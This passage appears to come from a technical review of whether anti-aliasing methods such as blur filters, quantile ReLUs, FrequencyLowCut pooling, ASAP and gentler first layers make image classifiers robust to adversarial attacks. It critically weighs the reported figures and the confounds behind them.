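At ε = 4, the shares are 40% and 38% on CIFAR-10 and 12% and 9% on TinyImageNet. Anti-aliasing provides most of the gain against very faint attacks on small images, but almost none at ε = 8, the usual bound for CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained networks now reach about 75% accuracy at that bound.

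One plausible reason for the decline is that a faint attack depends on patterns that the network amplifies strongly, and the filters weaken many of these. With a larger ε, the attacker can make coarser patterns strong enough to work, and these pass through the filters.

The shares compare the improvement from the modifications with the improvement from adversarial training. Because adversarial training still leaves many attacks successful, the shares do not measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from aliasing. The modifications also do more than reduce aliasing, so their improvement may have other causes.

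### What else the modifications change

Blurring weakens fine noise whether or not a stride follows. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba partly controlled for this by testing an otherwise ordinary network that first blurs the image with the filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. The blur raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 from 11.7% to 29.7%, more than a third of the improvement from the full set of changes. The fraction was similar for VGG-11. The initial blur made almost no difference on TinyImageNet.

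The control shows that a simple blur of the input can't explain the whole improvement. But a blur before the first layer also reduces aliasing in that layer, and the full version blurs many times. A better control would apply the same filters in a network without strides.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also tested the filters and the quantile ReLU separately. In VGG-11, the filters alone were about as effective as the combination. In ResNet-50, the combination was much more robust than the filters alone, while the quantile ReLU alone helped only a little. The highest share in the table, 79%, therefore depends heavily on the quantile ReLU.

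The quantile ReLU makes the network more linear. If 90% of a feature map is negative, an ordinary ReLU sets that 90% to zero, while the quantile ReLU shifts the map first and sets at most 40% to zero. A network with this limit can represent fewer complicated functions, which could change its robustness even if it had no aliasing.

The quantile ReLU can also cancel uniform offsets if the network computes the quantile separately for each image. If every value in a feature map rises by the same amount, so does the quantile, and the two changes cancel as long as the quantile stays negative. A stride of 2 turns alternating noise of +ε and −ε into such an offset. But an attacker could also create an offset without aliasing, by brightening every pixel, and the quantile ReLU would cancel that too.

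The modified networks lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, with ResNet-50 falling from 66.6% to 48.5% on TinyImageNet and from 93.6% to 87.4% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on TinyImageNet less, to 55.6%, and gave much higher robustness. Removing aliasing does not have to reduce accuracy this much, since the alias-free ConvNeXt loses only about one point on ImageNet. Part of the loss probably comes from the filters. They have only three to seven taps, and their cutoff is half the highest frequency the coarser grid can represent, so they discard detail that would not have aliased.

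Most of the robustness came from the early layers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba divided each network into five blocks and modified the blocks in order, starting from the input. Modifying the first two or three gave nearly the full effect, except for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. This fits the aliasing view, because fine noise reaches the early strides first, but blurring the noise early would produce the same pattern.

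### How far to trust the attacks

The anti-aliased networks resist one-step attacks much better than multi-step ones. At ε = 8, the anti-aliased ResNet-50 classified 39.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under FGSM, a one-step attack, but only 5.7% under PGD, which takes multiple steps. The adversarially trained network scored 51.3% under FGSM and 42.1% under PGD. With L2 attacks of the same nominal strength, the anti-aliased network scored 64.5% under the one-step version and 14.4% under PGD. Its good one-step results are therefore mostly due to the weakness of the attack.

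Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that their modifications cannot mislead a gradient-based attack, since every layer is differentiable and works the same way in training and testing. These properties rule out some common failures of such attacks, but a differentiable network can still have gradients that point in unhelpful directions. For example, one network in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* contained only standard differentiable layers, yet after catastrophic overfitting its accuracy was 90.4% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD.

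PGD with 20 steps is also weaker than AutoAttack, which adds targeted attacks and one that needs no gradients. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered one network's robust accuracy from 38.4% to 36.7% and another's from 11.8% to 3.8%. A drop of a few points would erase most of the improvement from anti-aliasing at ε = 8 but little of the 50-point improvement at ε = 2, although the networks might lose more than a few points under AutoAttack.

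### Anti-aliasing combined with adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also adversarially trained networks with only the first two blocks modified. They trained against L∞ attacks and then tested both kinds. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD at the highest strength, 8.

| Network and images | L2, adversarial training | L2, combined | L∞, adversarial training | L∞, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
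| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 39.5% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 37.1% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 26.3% | 47.1% | 18.8% | 15.5% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 20.6% | 33.6% | 9.5% | 7.9% |

The combination gained 3 to 21 points under L2 attacks and lost 1 to 3 points under strong L∞ attacks. Under weak L∞ attacks, it did about as well as adversarial training alone or slightly better. Accuracy on clean images barely fell, and it rose by about 2 points for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

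The gains fit the argument that subsampling helps an attacker most under an L2 bound. However, none of these networks were trained against L2 attacks. Such training might bring a similar improvement without any filters, and the experiment did not include that comparison.

The ResNet-50 result on TinyImageNet needs checking with a stronger attack. The network's accuracy fell only from 57.0% on clean images to 47.1% under the strongest L2 attack, but to 15.5% under the L∞ attack. The network may resist L2 attacks, or PGD may have failed to find perturbations that would fool it.

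Modifying all five blocks usually lengthened training by 10–30%, compared with 200–300% for adversarial training.

### An exact filter before each stride

FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling changes only the subsampling, which makes its effect easier to interpret. It halves the width and height of a feature map in three steps:

1. Compute the spectrum of the feature map.
2. Keep only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction.
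3. Transform the result back.

For a 32×32 feature map, the second step keeps a 16×16 block of the spectrum, which becomes a 16×16 feature map. This filter is as exact as the one in the alias-free ConvNeXt, but the ReLUs are still unfiltered, so the network as a whole is not alias-free.

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* tested the effect of removing aliasing from a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Robust accuracy rose from 7.2% to 10.0% under a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, and from 6.7% to 11.3% under an L2 attack. The paper concludes that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust, because the large number of dimensions leaves other weaknesses.

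The same change improved robustness to shifts far more. Consistency rose from 86.5% to 94.5%, so the network gave inconsistent answers 59% less often. The share of images it misclassified under the 1/255 attack fell by only 3%, from 92.9% to 90.0%. Within a single network design, aliasing in the strides accounts for much of the sensitivity to shifts but very little of the sensitivity to attacks.

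This effect is much smaller than the 50-point improvement in Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's ResNet-50, which faced an attack twice as large. The two experiments differ in architecture and training, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But FLC pooling filters more exactly before each stride, so it should have helped more if strides were the main weakness. Most of the larger improvement probably came from the filtered and quantile ReLUs, or from the general loss of fine detail.

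*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* cuts off the spectrum abruptly, which causes ripples around sharp edges in the feature map. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, call these ripples spectral leakage and try to reduce them. Their method, ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling), multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window before cropping it:

H(n) = α − (1 − α) cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46.

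The window gives the lowest frequencies, which are in the middle of the spectrum, a weight of 1 and gradually reduces the weight toward the edges. The weight is α, about 0.54, where the crop begins. The spectrum therefore still drops abruptly to zero there, but from about half the height, so the ripples should be weaker without disappearing.

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, ASAP changed accuracy under a mild PGD-type attack by −0.8 to +2.7 points across four architectures. FLC pooling made two of the four less robust than ordinary subsampling did. These results, averaged over five training runs, give little support to the idea that subsampling without aliasing makes an ordinarily trained network robust.

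On ImageNet, the gain again depended heavily on the type of attack. ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM at 1/255 rose from 36.0% with ordinary strides to 57.7% with ASAP. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, it rose from 0.07% to 0.67%. None of the five architectures exceeded 1.4% under APGD, with or without ASAP. The ordinary networks were pretrained models from a software library, so differences in training may have contributed to the FGSM gain.

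A related method for outlining objects moves high frequencies to lower ones before subsampling, so the network can keep their information. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports less aliasing, better accuracy and better robustness to attacks. The method also preserves detail that other networks lose, so its robustness may not come from the reduction in aliasing.

### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

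FLC pooling was designed mainly for FGSM training, where catastrophic overfitting coincides with a sharp rise in aliasing. Grabinski also found that successful attacks shift toward high frequencies after this overfitting. If the vulnerability that appears then depends on aliasing in the network's strided layers, filtering before downsampling should prevent it.

The experiments in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* seem to confirm this. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks after FGSM training, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

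| Subsampling | Clean, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, PreAct ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.9% | 3.8% | 82.3% | 28.5% |
| BlurPool | 86.2% | 0.1% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive blur | 90.4% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 5.9% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 36.7% | 84.9% | 38.4% |

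Only FLC pooling prevented the collapse in both architectures. BlurPool and the adaptive blur, which only reduce aliasing, offered no protection. Taken at face value, this means even a little aliasing is enough for the collapse.

The improvement of more than 36 points came from preventing a collapse during training. FLC pooling helps much less when ordinary training does not collapse. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks collapsed, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.1% with ordinary subsampling, 12.4% with BlurPool and 15.4% with FLC pooling.

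Grabinski and colleagues repeated FGSM training three times for each network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under PGD at 8/255 across these runs.

| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9% | 32.2 ± 0.7% | 32.7 ± 0.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4% | 29.7 ± 11.8% | 37.6 ± 0.2% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4% | 33.2 ± 0.2% | 33.2 ± 0.1% |

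The large standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed. The numbers are consistent with one run near zero and two near 32% for the ordinary ResNet-18, and one near zero and two near 35% for the ordinary Wide ResNet. If so, ASAP improved on the successful ordinary runs by only 1 to 3 points. The PreAct ResNet-18 never collapsed in this experiment, and both methods improved it by less than a point.

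FLC pooling did not always prevent a collapse either, although downsampling without aliasing may make one less likely. The Wide ResNet results with FLC pooling are consistent with two runs near 38% and one near 13%.

Another test in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* makes it less clear that aliasing was the cause. The test added a second path that isolated the high frequencies, subsampled them with an ordinary stride and added them to the filtered feature map. Everything this path contributes is aliased. If the two paths have equal weight, their sum is exactly what an ordinary stride would have kept of the same feature map, because subsampling is linear. The network should then have been as likely to collapse as one with ordinary strides. Instead, its accuracy under PGD was 38.0%, compared with 38.4% for FLC pooling alone.

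This suggests that some other difference protected the network. For example, FLC pooling shrinks the feature map before the next convolution, while a strided convolution shrinks it afterward. Chance may also have contributed, since the ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 collapsed in one paper and not in the other. Repeated runs with and without the second path would settle this with little compute.

Whatever the mechanism, FLC pooling makes fast adversarial training more useful. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with FLC pooling took 35 seconds per pass through the training data and reached a robust accuracy of 38.4%. With ordinary strides, PGD training took 115 seconds per pass and reached 40.4%, while a more elaborate method took 179 seconds and reached 49.4%. The paper's comparison of training methods labels these accuracies as AutoAttack results, but at least the FLC pooling figure comes from PGD attacks.

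On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training reached 27.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. Earlier ResNet-50s with ordinary strides had reached 26.2% with fast FGSM training and 35.0% when trained with a multi-step attack, so the training method made more difference than the filter.

### Gentler first layers in adversarial training

Vision transformers and ConvNeXts begin with large strides, which makes their first layers likely places for aliasing. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced these layers with several small convolutions, using two 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2 in ConvNeXt and four in the transformer. A normalization and a GELU follow each convolution, so the network can process fine detail before the next stride.

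Singh and colleagues trained the networks against L∞ attacks of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. They also tested the networks against L2 and L1 attacks, which had not appeared in training. L1 attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Network | First layers | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | One large stride | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
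| ConvNeXt-T | Small convolutions | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | One large stride | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Small convolutions | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The new layers improved robustness to L∞ attacks by 1 to 4 points and to the unfamiliar attacks by 10 points or more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found a similar pattern when they combined filters with adversarial training. The gains were smaller in large models. In ConvNeXt-B, after shorter training, L∞ robustness barely changed and L2 robustness rose by 1.5 points.

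Singh and colleagues leave open why the small convolutions help so much against L1 and L2 attacks. Their tests of other first layers for ConvNeXt-T allow a rough check of whether aliasing is the reason.

| First convolution | Second convolution | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, stride 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 67.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| 7×7, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
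| 5×5, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

The top two rows have the same filter sizes but divide the stride differently. Spreading the stride over two layers added 4 points under L∞ but less than 1 point under L2. The L∞ advantage largely disappeared when training started from a network that already classified clean images well.

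The lower three rows have the same strides and differ in the size of the first filter. L2 robustness rose by 9 points as the filter shrank from 7×7 to 3×3. If aliasing were the main problem, a larger filter should have done better, because it can learn a better blur. These differences are uncertain, since the gap between the 5×5 and 3×3 versions became negligible once the researchers pretrained both networks on clean images. Still, the table contains no evidence that smaller strides caused the large L2 gains.

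The transformer results are similar. Singh and colleagues replaced the four strides of 2 with two strides of 4, followed by two convolutions without a stride. L∞ robustness fell from 43.3% to 39.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 68.0% to 64.6%. L2 robustness hardly changed, going from 46.3% to 45.8%, and L1 robustness rose from 27.0% to 33.2%. Abrupt early subsampling therefore does not weaken a network against every kind of attack.

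According to a theorem in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), if a network's first layer is a low-pass filter, doubling the filter's width can cut the energy of random noise in its output to a quarter. This does not show that large first filters protect against adversarial attacks, because random noise is spread over all frequencies, while an attacker can choose the ones that the filter lets through. Trained first layers also need not be low-pass filters.

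### Networks with no aliasing at all

All the networks in these experiments still alias somewhere. FLC pooling and ASAP leave the nonlinearities unfiltered, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's short filters only reduce aliasing. The most direct test would be a pixel attack on a fully alias-free classifier, but none of the works reviewed includes one. Their "adversarial" tests of such networks use shifts. For instance, Scanvic and colleagues searched for the worst translation of an image in quarter-pixel steps.

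Adversarially training an alias-free network would take a lot of compute, since the alias-free ConvNeXt already takes five times as long to train as the ordinary one. Attacking a network that has already been trained would take much less. A useful experiment would be to run AutoAttack on three ConvNeXts with ordinary training: the standard version, one with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), and the alias-free one. APS adds shift invariance without removing aliasing, so including it would help separate the effects of invariance and alias removal on robustness.

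The alias-free ConvNeXt's polynomial nonlinearities could distort the comparison. The slope of a squared term grows with its input, so large feature values could amplify a perturbation even without aliasing. The alias-free XCiT would be a better choice for a second test because it keeps the GELU, whose slope stays bounded.
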